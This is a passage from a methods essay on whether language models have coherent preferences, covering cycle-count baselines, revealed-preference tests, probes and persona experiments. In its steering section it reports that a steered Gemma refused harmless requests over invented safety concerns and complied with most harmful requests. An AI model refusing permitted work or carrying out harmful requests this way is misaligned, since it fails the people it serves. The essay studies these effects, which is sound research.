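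The count requires only the number of wins for each option. In any three options that do not form a cycle, exactly one beats the other two. An option with s wins is therefore the top option in s(s − 1)/2 triples, one for each pair of options that it beats. Subtracting these from the total number of triples leaves the cycles:

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2

Here T is the number of cycles, n is the number of options, and the sum covers every option. Five options make ten triples. If their wins are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the sum is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10, so there are no cycles. If each option wins twice, the sum is 5, which leaves five cycles, the most possible with five options.

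Kendall and Babington Smith converted the count into a coefficient of consistency, which is 1 minus the count divided by its maximum. Transitive choices score 1, and choices with as many cycles as possible score 0. With five options, a score of 0.5 is no better than chance, because coin tosses produce an average of 2.5 cycles out of a possible 5. The average score for coin tosses falls to about 0.06 with 50 options and about 0.006 with 500.

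Coin tosses are a weak baseline because they give every option the same chance against every other, an assumption that Chatterjee and Bhattacharya say is often unrealistic. Suppose instead that we rank the 500 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* at random, and a program picks the higher-ranked outcome in each pair with probability p. The chance that any three outcomes form a cycle is p(1 − p). If the program follows the ranking 97.4% of the time, 2.5% of triples form cycles, the same rate as GPT-4o, even though the ranking is arbitrary.

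A low cycle rate also doesn't guarantee that a chooser would produce the same ranking again. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) describe a method that draws a new random ranking for each round of comparisons. It never forms a cycle within a round, but its rankings from different rounds are unrelated. They also had three language models decide who should get housing support or emergency care first. Llama consistently had the fewest cycles, while Qwen's rankings changed least between rounds.

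A cycle count can also miss real departures from a model that gives each option a single score. In the simulations in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026), Kendall and Babington Smith's test had limited power to detect such departures because it examines options only in threes.

### How often random choosers pass

Economists have a similar problem when they test whether shoppers behave as if they were maximising a utility function. Suppose a shopper has $12 a day to spend on apples and oranges. On Monday, apples cost $1 and oranges cost $2, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 5 oranges. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys 5 apples and 2 oranges. On each day, the shopper could have bought the other day's basket for $9 and had $3 left for more fruit. If more fruit is always better, no utility function fits both choices.

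A shopper who chose at random would usually avoid this contradiction. Suppose this shopper spends all $12 each day, with every split between the two fruits equally likely. A contradiction requires fewer than 4 apples on Monday and fewer than 4 oranges on Tuesday. Each has a probability of one third, so a random shopper fails the test one time in nine and passes it 89% of the time, which makes passing poor evidence that a shopper has preferences.

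Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, turned this idea into a standard measure, the power index. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, describe it as the share of randomly generated data sets that violate utility maximisation. The index is 11% for the apples and oranges. It would be zero if prices stayed the same on Tuesday and the shopper's budget doubled, because any basket bought on Tuesday would have been too expensive on Monday.

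Real data can come close to that case. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) cites earlier work showing that tests on annual spending may be weak, because incomes grow while relative prices stay fairly stable. It also mentions an experiment in which even very drunk people chose fairly consistently.

Bronars's method goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1962 that random choice can produce patterns that look like rational behaviour. The best-known of these patterns is that people buy less of something when its price rises. If shoppers split $10 at random between apples and other goods, they spend $5 on apples on average, which buys five apples at $1 each but only two and a half at $2. *Tests of Competing Theories of Consumer Choice and the Representative Consumer Hypothesis* (1987) describes falling demand of this kind as a possible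 "incidental by-product" of a process that maximises nothing. An economist who saw only the totals might conclude that the shoppers had sensible preferences, even though their budgets had produced the pattern.

Many economists measure the consistency of choices on an index from 0 to 1, on which GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997. Varian suggested 0.95 as a cut-off but admitted that his reasons were mainly sentimental. Cherchye and colleagues instead compare a shopper's choices with random ones. They take the proportions in which the shopper bought the goods and shuffle them among the shopper's budgets. They conclude that the shopper is approximately maximising utility only if the real choices score clearly higher than the shuffled ones.

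We can calculate the same kind of pass rate for transitivity. If a coin toss decides each pairwise choice, the whole set is transitive 75% of the time with three options, 12% of the time with five, and about once in ten million tries with ten. A test on hundreds of outcomes therefore has excellent power against random choice, so the economists' worry about weak tests doesn't apply to *Utility Engineering* in that respect.

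The test cannot rule out a scoring rule, however, because a noiseless program that counts words passes it regardless of the number of outcomes. Beating the random chooser shows only that a model's answers have some order.

### A single ordering with noise

A more demanding null model assumes that the chooser has one score for each option and that noise causes all of its inconsistencies. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether this assumption holds for seven open models. The models ranged from OLMo 3, with 7 billion parameters, to Qwen 3.6, with 35 billion. Each model compared every pair in four sets of 50 items:

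- **Jokes.** Which joke is funnier?
- **Moral dilemmas.** Which of two people should a runaway car sacrifice?
- **City populations.** Which US city has the greater population?
- **Half-lives.** Which radioactive isotope has the longer half-life, meaning the time that half of a sample takes to decay?

The researchers used four versions of the instructions, presented each pair in both orders, and labelled the items with random letters. They sampled several answers for each pair to estimate how often each item won.

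The test uses strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A's win rate against C is at least as high as the higher of those two rates. A single ordering of options by score has this property when the noise is the same for every option, because the gap between the scores of A and C is at least as large as either of the other two gaps, and a larger gap produces a higher win rate.

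Suppose A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. There is no violation if A beats C 90% of the time, but a rate of 75% is 5 percentage points short of 80%, even though A still usually wins and there is no cycle. Chawla and colleagues average these shortfalls over all triples, counting zero where there is none, and call the result the deficit.

Real data will have some deficit by chance, because a limited number of answers gives only a rough estimate of each win rate. The null model shows how much to expect:

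1. The researchers calculate each item's average win rate against all the others, known as its Borda count.
2. They fit a curve that predicts the win rate for a pair from the gap between the two Borda counts. The curve can have any shape, as long as it never falls when the gap grows and gives 50% when the gap is zero.
3. They use the curve to simulate 1,000 sets of answers, with as many answers for each pair as in the real data.
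4. They calculate the deficit in each simulated set and count how often it is at least as large as the real one.

The curve can have any shape, so the test doesn't assume normally distributed noise. But it uses Borda counts in place of the underlying scores, an approximation that works best when the scores are fairly close together.

The real deficits were larger than chance would explain for nearly every combination of model and task. For example, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

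Differences in instructions or presentation order could have caused this excess, since each might produce its own ranking. The researchers therefore repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of instructions and presentation order. For the 27 combinations of model and task with reported results, the excess remained significant at the 5% level in every test.

The result is strong evidence against the simplest version of the single-score explanation, at least for these models. But it doesn't apply to every random utility model, although Chawla and colleagues suggest it does. The Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* gives each option its own variance, and unequal variances can violate strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose A, B and C have average scores of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. Then A beats B 92% of the time and B beats C 63% of the time,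 but A beats C only 74% of the time, when strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 92%. The order of the average scores never changes, and the shortfall comes from the large variance in C's scores.

However, unequal variances cannot explain the cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman. In a Thurstonian model, the option with the higher average score wins more than half the time, so the usual winners cannot form a cycle. Chawla and colleagues do not report how many of their violations were cycles in which each option usually beat the next.

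A study of film choices suggests the opposite. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which of two films they preferred. Jee and Shaw then simulated choices using a fitted Bradley–Terry model, which is similar to the Thurstonian model but uses a slightly different curve.

| Source of choices | Share of triples forming cycles |
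|---|---|
| Language models | 3.8–12.7% |
| Simulated choices from the fitted scores | 16.1–19.9% |
| Coin tosses | 25% |

Each of the eight models had fewer cycles than the simulation based on its own fitted scores. Jee and Shaw found the same pattern for strong stochastic transitivity and concluded that the models were more coherent than the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Jee and Shaw set the temperature to zero, so a model almost always gave the same answer when they repeated a question, whereas their simulation added fresh noise to each comparison. They also averaged only about one comparison per pair for each model (20,000 comparisons across the 19,900 pairs of 200 films), which is enough to look for cycles but gives little information about win rates. Chawla and colleagues sampled each pair repeatedly at the models'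 default temperatures, so their study better tests whether one score and ordinary noise can explain a model's win rates.

### Several orderings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model contains several orderings and uses different ones on different occasions. They compare this to an election, where voters who each have consistent opinions can collectively produce a cycle. A model might acquire several orderings because millions of people with conflicting values wrote its training text.

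To test the idea, they fitted a mixture of up to five orderings. For each question, the mixture picks an ordering k at random, with some orderings more likely than others. It then chooses item i over item j with probability

αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)

Here θᵢₖ is the score of item i in ordering k. The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The number αₖ is the share of questions that the mixture answers by tossing a coin, which allows for a model that picks at random when a dilemma is hard.

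The researchers summarise each mixture with an effective number of orderings. Two equally common orderings count as 2, while a 90/10 split between two orderings counts as about 1.4. For the moral dilemmas, the number ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B, which mostly spared children and pregnant women, to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

They also fitted the mixture to answers from people who took part in the original Moral Machine experiment, the source of the dilemmas. The most common ordering accounted for 59% of the human answers and resembled Gemma 4's. Another accounted for 26% and favoured doctors and executives over children and pregnant women.

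A mixture has more parameters than a single ordering, so it will usually fit the same data better. To test whether that explained the better fit, the researchers divided the pairs into five groups, fitted the models to four groups and predicted win rates in the fifth. The mixture matched or beat the single-ordering models in most cases. It improved predictions most on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives, and little or not at all on the jokes and the city populations.

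The exact number of orderings is less certain. On simulated data, the researchers' method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five, so DeepSeek's 4.89 is only a rough estimate. They also acknowledge that correlated noise could look like several orderings.

Mixing orderings doesn't seem to explain all of the inconsistency either. For Gemma 3 12B, the mixture model found only one ordering for each of the jokes, cities and half-lives tasks. A single ordering in this model always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, yet Gemma 3's deficits on all three tasks were larger than chance would explain. Some of its choices may depend on the particular pair, like those of Tversky's employer, who switches between IQ and experience.

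None of this counts against language models having preferences, since a person's priorities can also change from one occasion to the next. The program that counts words with random errors would pass the single-ordering test because its errors are equally large for every option. So a language model could fail a coherence test that a program without preferences passes.

### Why these models can still be predictable

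Accuracy counts only the usual winner of each pair, so a model can fail the single-ordering test and still be easy to predict. Suppose a chooser ranks the options A, B, C on 70% of occasions and C, A, B on the other 30%. Its win rates are:

- A beats B 100% of the time.
- B beats C 70% of the time.
- A beats C 70% of the time.

Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C 100% of the time, so the actual rate of 70% falls 30 percentage points short. The scores 3, 2 and 1 still predict the usual winner in every pair, so their accuracy is 100%.

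The median excess deficits in the seven models ranged from 0.02 to 9.2 percentage points, depending on the model and task. Shifts that small would rarely change which option usually wins in a lopsided pair.

### Factual questions as a control

The city and half-life questions match the other two tasks in format but don't ask for a preference. If coherence were a sign of preferences, the factual answers should look different from the answers on the other two tasks. In the table comparing the four tasks, the excess deficit is the amount by which the real deficit exceeded the one expected by chance, with the instructions and presentation order held fixed. Each figure is the median over the models with results.

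| Task | Models with essentially one ordering | Median excess deficit |
|---|---|---|
| City populations | 3 of 7 | 1.7 points |
| Jokes | 2 of 7 | 2.4 points |
| Half-lives | 3 of 7 | 3.6 points |
| Moral dilemmas | 1 of 7 | 7.8 points |

The jokes fall between the two factual tasks, so the deficit does not separate questions of taste from questions of fact. The moral dilemmas produced the least coherent answers. These results cover only four tasks and seven fairly small models, but they hint that coherence depends on how clear the answer seems to a model, whether or not the question is about values.

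When asked which of two cities was larger, Gemma 4 31B produced a single ordering that closely followed real populations. The ordering reflects the model's stable estimates of city size and is no reason to conclude that it prefers New York to Denver.

A single ordering doesn't require knowledge of the subject. Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and OLMo 3 each produced a single ordering of the half-lives. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with partial knowledge switch between several mistaken rankings, while models without such knowledge produce "a single uninformative ranking". If they are right, less knowledge can make a model's rankings more coherent.

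Factual answers can also look like a conflict of values. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues interpret several orderings as confusion when the question is about cities and as a plurality of values when it is about moral dilemmas. Both interpretations are plausible, but a researcher could not choose between them from the win rates without knowing what the question was.

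### Asking a neutral question about the same options

Comparing cities with moral dilemmas changes both the options and the question, so a better control would change only the question. Researchers could reuse the 500 outcomes, answer letters and fitting procedure from Mazeika and colleagues, and ask which description is longer or which kind of event newspapers discuss more often. The model has no obvious stake in how either question is answered.

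If the answers to the neutral question had just as few cycles and fitted a utility function just as well, coherence on the original question would be evidence that the model can apply a criterion consistently, but not that it has preferences. The same experiment could be run on models of different capability. If more capable models also gave more coherent answers about newspaper coverage, emerging values would not be needed to explain why *Utility Engineering* found that coherence rises with capability.

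Newspaper coverage would be a better neutral question than length because a model has to estimate it, much as it has to weigh a kayak against a fall in global poverty. Length has an exact answer, so a model that judged it well would be almost perfectly transitive, and a defender of the original conclusion could reasonably call the comparison rigged. Several neutral questions of varying difficulty would be better still.

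Orderly answers to a neutral question wouldn't show that the model lacks preferences. A person can rank holidays by price as consistently as by enjoyment and still enjoy some more than others. If answers about preference were clearly more coherent than answers to equally difficult neutral questions, defenders would have a result that general consistency could not explain, though a learned desirability score still could.

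No published study appears to have run this control, although a less visible one may exist. Of the deliberate attempts, Jee and Shaw's came closest. They asked four of their models both which film they preferred and which they would recommend to a general audience. Rankings from three wordings about preference, such as "like more" and "closer to your taste", correlated with one another at about 0.85, but with the recommendation ranking at only about 0.3. The models could therefore rank the same films quite differently depending on the question. However, the recommendation question is not neutral, because recommending a film still involves judging how good it is for someone.

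Blumer and colleagues accidentally ran something close to a null model. The wording "put first" turned a choice between numbers into a sorting task, which made the answers far more orderly than a question about preference did. This fits the idea that coherence reflects a clear criterion, but a model has little reason to prefer one bare number to another.

A full version of the control would also compare the two sets of utilities to see whether the model's stated preferences closely follow, say, its estimates of newspaper coverage. Even if both sets of answers came from a single score, noise would keep the utilities from matching perfectly, so researchers would need to know how large a difference to expect from noise alone.

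Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, shows how to find this out by simulation. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system, such as being shut down or losing its memory between conversations. The questions came in five formats, including forced choices and direct requests for an exchange rate. Three models, including Claude, gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. Among the other five, 87.6% of the variation that distinguished one model's ratings from another's depended on the question format.

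Some of that could have been measurement error, so Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which format had no effect. Each simulated model's answers in all five formats came from one fixed set of utilities. The correct figure for these studies was zero, but the analysis gave 27.8% on average and 44.2% at most. A researcher who expected zero would have mistaken noise for an effect of format. The real figure of 87.6% was still well above anything in the simulations.

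The same method would work for comparing the preference question with a neutral one. Researchers could simulate a model that uses one score to answer both questions, then measure how far apart noise alone puts the two sets of utilities. If the real sets were no further apart than the simulated ones, the researchers would have no evidence that the preference question measured anything more than the neutral question did.

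## Feature baselines: how much of the utility the text alone predicts

A feature baseline predicts each option's fitted utility from descriptive properties of its text alone, such as word count. It uses only the model's original answers, whereas a neutral question requires a second set to compare them with. If word counts predicted the utilities almost perfectly, there would be little reason to talk about values. Something about the model's choices would still need explaining if a good description of the options predicted the utilities badly.

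### How the regression works

The method has four steps:

1. Collect pairwise choices and fit a utility for each option.
2. Describe each option with numbers. These can be hand-picked features, such as the word count or the largest numeral, or an embedding from a separate model, called a text encoder.
3. Use some of the options to learn how the numbers relate to the utilities, then predict the utilities of the other options.
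4. Compare the accuracy of these predictions with the limit set by noise in the utilities.

The third step is often a ridge regression. It multiplies each number xₖ in an option's description by a weight wₖ, adds up the results with a constant c, and uses the total as the predicted utility û. The procedure chooses the weights and the constant that minimise

Σ (uᵢ − ûᵢ)² + λ Σ wₖ²

where uᵢ is the fitted utility of option i. The first sum penalises errors. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the balance between the two. An embedding can contain more numbers than there are options, so a regression without the second sum could match every training utility exactly and still predict new ones badly.

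The usual measure of success is the Pearson correlation between predicted and fitted utilities. Its square is the share of the variation in utilities that the predictions account for.

Fitted utilities contain noise because they come from a limited number of answers, so even a perfect description would correlate with them at less than 1. Researchers can measure this noise by collecting the answers twice, fitting utilities to each set of answers, and computing the correlation R between the two sets of utilities. If the errors in the two sets are independent and equally large, a perfect predictor of the underlying utilities would correlate with either set at √R. Dividing the square of a description's correlation with the fitted utilities by R then gives the share of the reproducible variation that the description predicts.

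Suppose that R is 0.90, so the limit is about 0.95. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Description of each option | Correlation with fitted utilities | Share of reproducible variation |
|---|---|---|
| Word count | 0.19 | 4% |
| Count of pleasant and unpleasant words | 0.47 | 25% |
| Embedding from a text encoder | 0.76 | 64% |

Length would explain almost nothing here, and the encoder would leave 36% of the reproducible variation unexplained. A researcher who ignored the noise limit would put the unexplained share at 42%, which would include some measurement error.

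### Why whole topics should be held out

Suppose a model tends to choose mathematics problems and avoid requests for help with fraud. If researchers divide the tasks at random, both kinds will appear in the training set and the test set. A predictor can then do well from the topic alone. If differences between topics accounted for 60% of the variance in utilities, a predictor given only each task's topic would reach a correlation of about 0.77 with those utilities.

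A stricter test trains the predictor on every topic except one, predicts the utilities for the missing topic, and repeats this for each topic in turn. The predictor can't succeed just by learning each topic's average utility, because it has no average for the missing topic. It has to find some property that goes with high utility across different kinds of task.

The test's strictness depends on how tasks are divided into topics. If "harmful requests" and "security and legal questions" are separate topics, a predictor can learn from one that the other is likely to score low. The test is also less strict if researchers pool predictions across held-out topics instead of computing a correlation within each one. A pooled correlation can be high because the predictor places whole topics in the right order, even if it cannot rank the tasks within them.

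### The probes in *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika and colleagues predicted utilities from the model's own activations instead of a separate description. They recorded its activations on one outcome at a time, then used the same preference data as before to train linear probes that predict the mean and variance of each outcome's Thurstonian score from those activations. They then checked how well the probes' utilities predicted the model's choices.

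The best probes were more accurate in more capable models, and in the larger models they were nearly as accurate as the ordinary fitted utilities. Probes were also more accurate on deeper layers. The researchers concluded that "utility representations" exist inside the models, and that value systems are therefore more than a pattern in the outputs.

The paper compares probes across layers and model sizes, and against the ordinary utilities, but it reports no comparison with a text-only baseline. A probe that recognised gifts, disasters and public policies could predict many choices, and so could an embedding from an encoder that had never made a choice. The high accuracy shows that the activations contain information related to the utilities, but not that they contain more of it than a good description of the outcomes would.

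The choice of test data could also be a problem. Mazeika and colleagues held out pairs of outcomes in the main experiment, and they do not describe holding out whole outcomes for the probes. If they held out only pairs, nearly every outcome in the test would also have appeared in training. There were only 500 outcomes, and a layer of a large language model produces thousands of numbers for each token (5,376 in the newer Gemma-3-27B). A linear probe with that many inputs can fit almost any utility to each outcome, even if the activations only differ between outcomes and contain no information about utility.

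The probes' accuracy improves with depth, which suggests that the activations represent more than the wording of the outcomes. The improvement with model size is hard to interpret, because larger models tend to have more activations per layer and their utilities are less noisy. Shuffling the utilities among the outcomes and retraining the probes would show how much of the accuracy came from having many activations to fit.

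### A probe with a text encoder as its rival

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, made the missing comparison for two newer models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. The options were tasks from five public collections, which covered real user requests, simple instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and prompts that put values in conflict.

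The project began with an online forum post, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, which includes the prompt. The prompt presents two tasks and instructs the model to choose one and complete it. The choice therefore has a small consequence, unlike a choice between news of a kayak and news of an asteroid.

After fitting Thurstonian utilities to the choices, the researchers showed the model each task by itself and recorded its activations around the end of the user's message, just before the model would answer. They then trained a linear probe to predict the task's utility from these activations. A reader of the forum post suggested that the probe might only detect which option the model was about to write about. The author replied that the probe never receives a pair of tasks, so it cannot compare them.

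Gilg and colleagues tested the probes on 4,000 new tasks. In a second test, they held out each of 14 topics in turn and pooled the predictions. The table gives the correlation between the probes' predictions and the fitted utilities.

| Model | New tasks, familiar topics | Held-out topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

The share of variation predicted falls from 75% to 70% for Gemma and from 89% to 76% for Qwen. Some of the Qwen probe's success therefore depended on training on the same topics, but most of it did not.

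Gilg and colleagues gave the text of each task to an encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and trained a linear predictor on its embeddings to match the same utilities. The probes beat this baseline for both models, on correlation and on the share of pairs whose winner they predicted. The gap widened when the researchers held out whole topics. They report the encoder's scores only in a chart, so we know the size of the gap less precisely than the probes' own results.

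In another experiment with Gemma, the researchers removed the probe's direction from the recorded activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The later probes predicted utilities nearly as well as the first on familiar topics, but on held-out topics accuracy collapsed once the first direction was removed. Many directions can therefore predict utilities by tracking facts about particular topics, and a test on familiar topics alone would have made them all look like measures of preference.

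### How the choice of encoder changed the result

The forum post used a much weaker baseline, a text encoder called all-MiniLM-L6-v2. It also tested the version of Gemma trained only to predict text, before it was trained as a chat assistant. The author reports that repeated measurements of the utilities correlated with the original ones at 0.94. This limits any predictor's correlation with the measured utilities to about 0.97, and it lets us estimate how much of the reproducible variation each baseline explains.

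| Source of the numbers | Correlation on held-out topics | Approximate share of reproducible variation |
|---|---|---|
| Small text encoder | 0.35 | 13% |
| Gemma before chat training | 0.63 | 42% |
| Gemma after chat training | 0.82 | 72% |

The post concluded that the meaning of the tasks explained some of the preference signal but not most of it. A reader objected that the encoder wasn't a fair baseline because it had only 22 million parameters, more than a thousand times fewer than Gemma, and suggested Qwen3-Embedding-8B instead. The author agreed, tried it, and reported that it got "almost all the way" to the performance of Gemma before chat training.

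A better encoder raised the baseline from about 13% to about 42% of the reproducible variation, while Gemma and its choices stayed the same. The first result had therefore mostly measured the limits of the small encoder. An even better encoder might shrink the probe's remaining advantage, so that advantage is an upper estimate of what a description of the tasks leaves out.

In the same discussion, the author raised another, less interesting explanation for the advantage of chat training. Chat training may cause a model to gather information about a request at the end of the user's message, so a probe placed there would work better whether or not the model valued anything. The two probes also used different positions, because the author had placed the one for the earlier version of Gemma at the last token of the prompt.

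As a control for this, the reader proposed training a probe on one model's activations to predict another model's utilities. If each model's activations predicted its own utilities best, the probes would be detecting something specific to that model. The author thought the result would be hard to interpret because different models have such similar preferences. The convergence Mazeika and colleagues reported would cause this difficulty, so the control would need two models whose choices clearly differ.

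### The same requests under an evil persona

A task's description stays the same when the model's attitude to the task changes. Gilg and colleagues used this to separate the two explanations. They gave the models personas, characters described in the prompt. One, Damien Kross, enjoys other people's suffering and finds constructive work disgusting. With this persona, Gemma tended to reverse its usual choices between tasks.

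The researchers took about 500 harmful requests and used a language model to help write a harmless version of each. They applied the probe and the encoder baseline, both trained only on the usual assistant's utilities, to these requests with and without the evil persona. The table gives the average score of the harmful requests minus that of the harmless ones, in standard deviations. They took these measurements on Gemma at the end of an answer they had supplied.

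| Predictor | Usual assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the usual assistant persona, both predictors scored harmful requests far lower than harmless ones. Under the evil persona, the probe scored harmful requests higher, as Gemma's choices in that role would suggest. A probe that only recognised harmful content would have kept giving them low scores. The encoder still scored harmful requests lower under the evil persona, but the gap shrank by about two thirds.

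This is the best evidence in the study that the probe detects more than a description, but the clean reversal appeared only on Gemma and only at that position. At the end of the user's message, the gap narrowed on both models without changing sign, and the encoder separated harmful from harmless requests better than the probe did. On Qwen, the gap also narrowed without changing sign at the end of the answer.

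Milder changes of attitude gave similar results on both models. In one test, the prompt told the model that it loved or hated a subject such as cheese, and the task involved that subject but was of an unrelated type, such as a mathematics problem about cheese. Changes in the probe's score correlated with changes in the model's choices at 0.86, and at 0.88 when the prompt also gave the model the opposite attitude to the type of task.

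In another experiment, the researchers wrote two versions of a ten-sentence biography that differed only in the last sentence. For example, one version said the person was fascinated by TED talks on AI, and the other said they found them painfully dull. The researchers then looked for the task, out of 50, whose score was higher in the enthusiastic version by the largest margin. It was the task matching the changed sentence in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

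Gilg and colleagues argue that a purely descriptive probe could not detect such a small edit. That is true of a probe that uses only the task, but an encoder that receives the whole prompt might detect the difference between "fascinated" and "painfully dull". This test is therefore less decisive against a good encoder than the reversal on Gemma.

The researchers also tested whether different personas share the same internal score. They fitted separate utilities for seven personas on Gemma, including the usual assistant, and trained a probe on each. Every probe predicted every other persona's utilities better than the training persona's own utilities did. But the average correlation was only about 0.44, and the predictions were biased toward the training persona's preferences.

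When the researchers instead trained Qwen itself to behave sadistically, the usual probe's correlation with the new utilities was −0.10. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* called the representation "largely shared across personas" in its conference abstract, but the October 2026 version says only that some preference information transfers.

### From predicting choices to changing them

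A probe can predict a model's choices from information that the model doesn't use to make them. To test whether Gemma uses the information, Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to its activations on the words of one task and subtracted it on the words of the other. When the added vector was 5% of the activations' usual size, swapping the two tasks' roles changed the probability of choosing a given task by 94 percentage points.

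The earlier forum post *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reported a shift of only about 17 points, on pairs where Gemma did not always make the same choice. It used a probe from layer 31 of Gemma's 62, while the later experiments found that steering works best around layer 23, which may explain much of the difference. Random directions had almost no average effect in the post's test, so the shift did not come from arbitrary disturbance to the network.

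The effect of steering depended on which task the researchers steered, and they could make the evil persona choose harmless work. If the direction simply made the model follow its persona more closely, steering would have pushed the evil persona toward harmful tasks whichever task they steered. Steering also changed Gemma's behaviour outside forced choices. Steered one way, Gemma refused harmless requests because of invented safety concerns. Steered the other way, it complied with 65% of harmful requests, compared with none normally, and sometimes turned down work as beneath it.

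Steering failed on Qwen. In a small trial with ten pairs of tasks, it shifted choices by −5 to +6 percentage points across six layers, and much stronger steering gave no clear trend. Yet the probe predicted utilities better at the layer tested on Qwen (0.946) than at the one steered on Gemma (0.874). So a probe's accuracy does not reliably indicate whether researchers can use it to change choices. The failure may be due to the method, because Qwen sends each token through only part of its network, and steering is known to work less well on such models.

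Even on Gemma, the direction was not necessary for the model's choices. When the researchers removed it from the activations during a choice, Gemma still chose the same task in 98% to 99% of pairs. Removing random directions changed more choices, with agreement between about 75% and 96%. Gilg and colleagues suggest that many directions contribute to a choice, so this one is not needed. They also mention that removing a single direction may be too small a change to matter, but this fits poorly with the effect of the random removals, which were just as small.

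The two results are compatible, because adding a strong signal can control a decision that normally depends on many weaker ones. But together they make it hard to call the direction *the* source of Gemma's preferences, and the researchers claim only that such a direction exists, not that it is the only one.

### What a strong or weak baseline would mean

The probe's advantage over the baseline does not neatly separate the part of the utilities that is preference from the part that isn't, partly because a text encoder also contains evaluative information. Gilg and colleagues point out that their baseline learned to predict utilities, so it may have picked up some evaluation of its own, and that evaluative features may be useful for modelling language in general. The earlier finding that an embedding's main direction often matched people's judgements of pleasantness supports their view.

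Encoders also differ in how much of this they contain. Developers usually build them for tasks like search, where texts about the same subject should get similar embeddings even if one praises it and the other condemns it. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) tunes an encoder to bring people's written opinions closer to the statements they would endorse, and checks the result against ratings from 0 to 6. Such an encoder would make a stronger baseline, but it would be odd to treat its success as evidence that utilities merely describe the text.

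**A strong baseline does not rule out a preference.** Suppose someone always chooses holidays that are warm, quiet and cheap. A regression on temperature, noise and price would predict their choices very well because it would capture their taste in holidays.

If the language model and the rest of the prompt stay the same, options differ only in their text, so the reproducible part of their utilities must depend on that text. In principle, a sufficiently good description of the text could predict all of that part, whatever produces the choices. A baseline measures how much of it a particular description predicts with a simple formula.

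The most informative baselines use features that are easy to interpret. If word count alone predicted 90% of the reproducible variation, the model would be following a rule about length, and claims about its values would be hard to defend. If an embedding of several thousand numbers predicted as much, researchers would still not know whether the prediction relied on topic, tone or what people welcome.

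A weak baseline is harder to use as evidence for preferences, as the small encoder showed. Bad features, too little training data or a nonlinear relationship could also produce a low score. A defender of the preference claim can try stronger encoders until the results stop improving, but this shows only that the model's activations contain something these encoders lack. That could be a preference, or it could be better information about the task, such as whether a mathematics problem is solvable or a request is secretly harmful.

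**A probe that beats the baseline may track a desirability score.** In the simplest version of this explanation, the score is a fixed estimate of what people in general call good. The reversal on Gemma counts against that version, because a fixed estimate would not make harmful requests attractive to Damien Kross. But a model could instead estimate what the current character would like. A person guessing what a villain would choose also adjusts their answers to the villain, and that adjustment is not evidence of the person's own preferences.

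The forum author defines an evaluative representation as one that encodes some value for the system and helps cause its choice of actions. Steering is good evidence that the representation in Gemma meets the second condition. The first is harder to establish, because Gemma may only be playing Kross, and an estimate of what Kross would enjoy encodes a value for Kross, not necessarily for Gemma. This is less of a problem if it is the character that has preferences. On that view, the usual assistant is also a character, and the score measures what the assistant wants.

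Independent ratings of desirability would again be a more direct test. People could rate how much they would welcome each task being done, how much a helpful assistant would want to do it, and how much Kross would. If these ratings predicted the utilities and the probe's scores up to the noise limit, a learned estimate of what each character likes would be enough to explain both. If the probe still predicted the utilities clearly better than the ratings did on held-out topics, the model would be using something that the ratings did not capture.

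Researchers could do the same with the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering*, starting with length and numerals, then adding pleasant words, a strong text encoder and people's ratings of each outcome. They could hold out one kind of outcome at a time, such as all the gifts. With 500 outcomes the estimates would be rough, but they would show whether the probes captured anything that a reader could not have predicted from the list.

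## Varying the options: tests that ask for more than a consistent order

Cycle rates and held-out accuracy measure how well a model's choices fit together, whatever the options are about. A more demanding test changes one option in a known way and compares the model's choices with a prediction of how they should change. If a gift gets better while the alternative stays the same, a model that prefers better gifts should pick that gift at least as often as before.

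The word-counting program can fail a test like this, because a better gift doesn't always need a longer description. A learned desirability score is more likely to pass, because it should rise when an outcome improves, just as a preference would. Passing may therefore show only that the model has learned what counts as an improvement.

### Seven versions of one outcome

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar used this method in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes from the list in *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write six new versions of each, three worse and three better, by changing one property. They call an outcome and its six new versions a ladder. Their slides include the ladder below, in which every feeling lasts ten minutes.

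| Step | Feeling described | Words in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Happiness beyond any earlier peak in the person's life | 41 |
| 6 | Happiness equal to the person's best moments | 27 |
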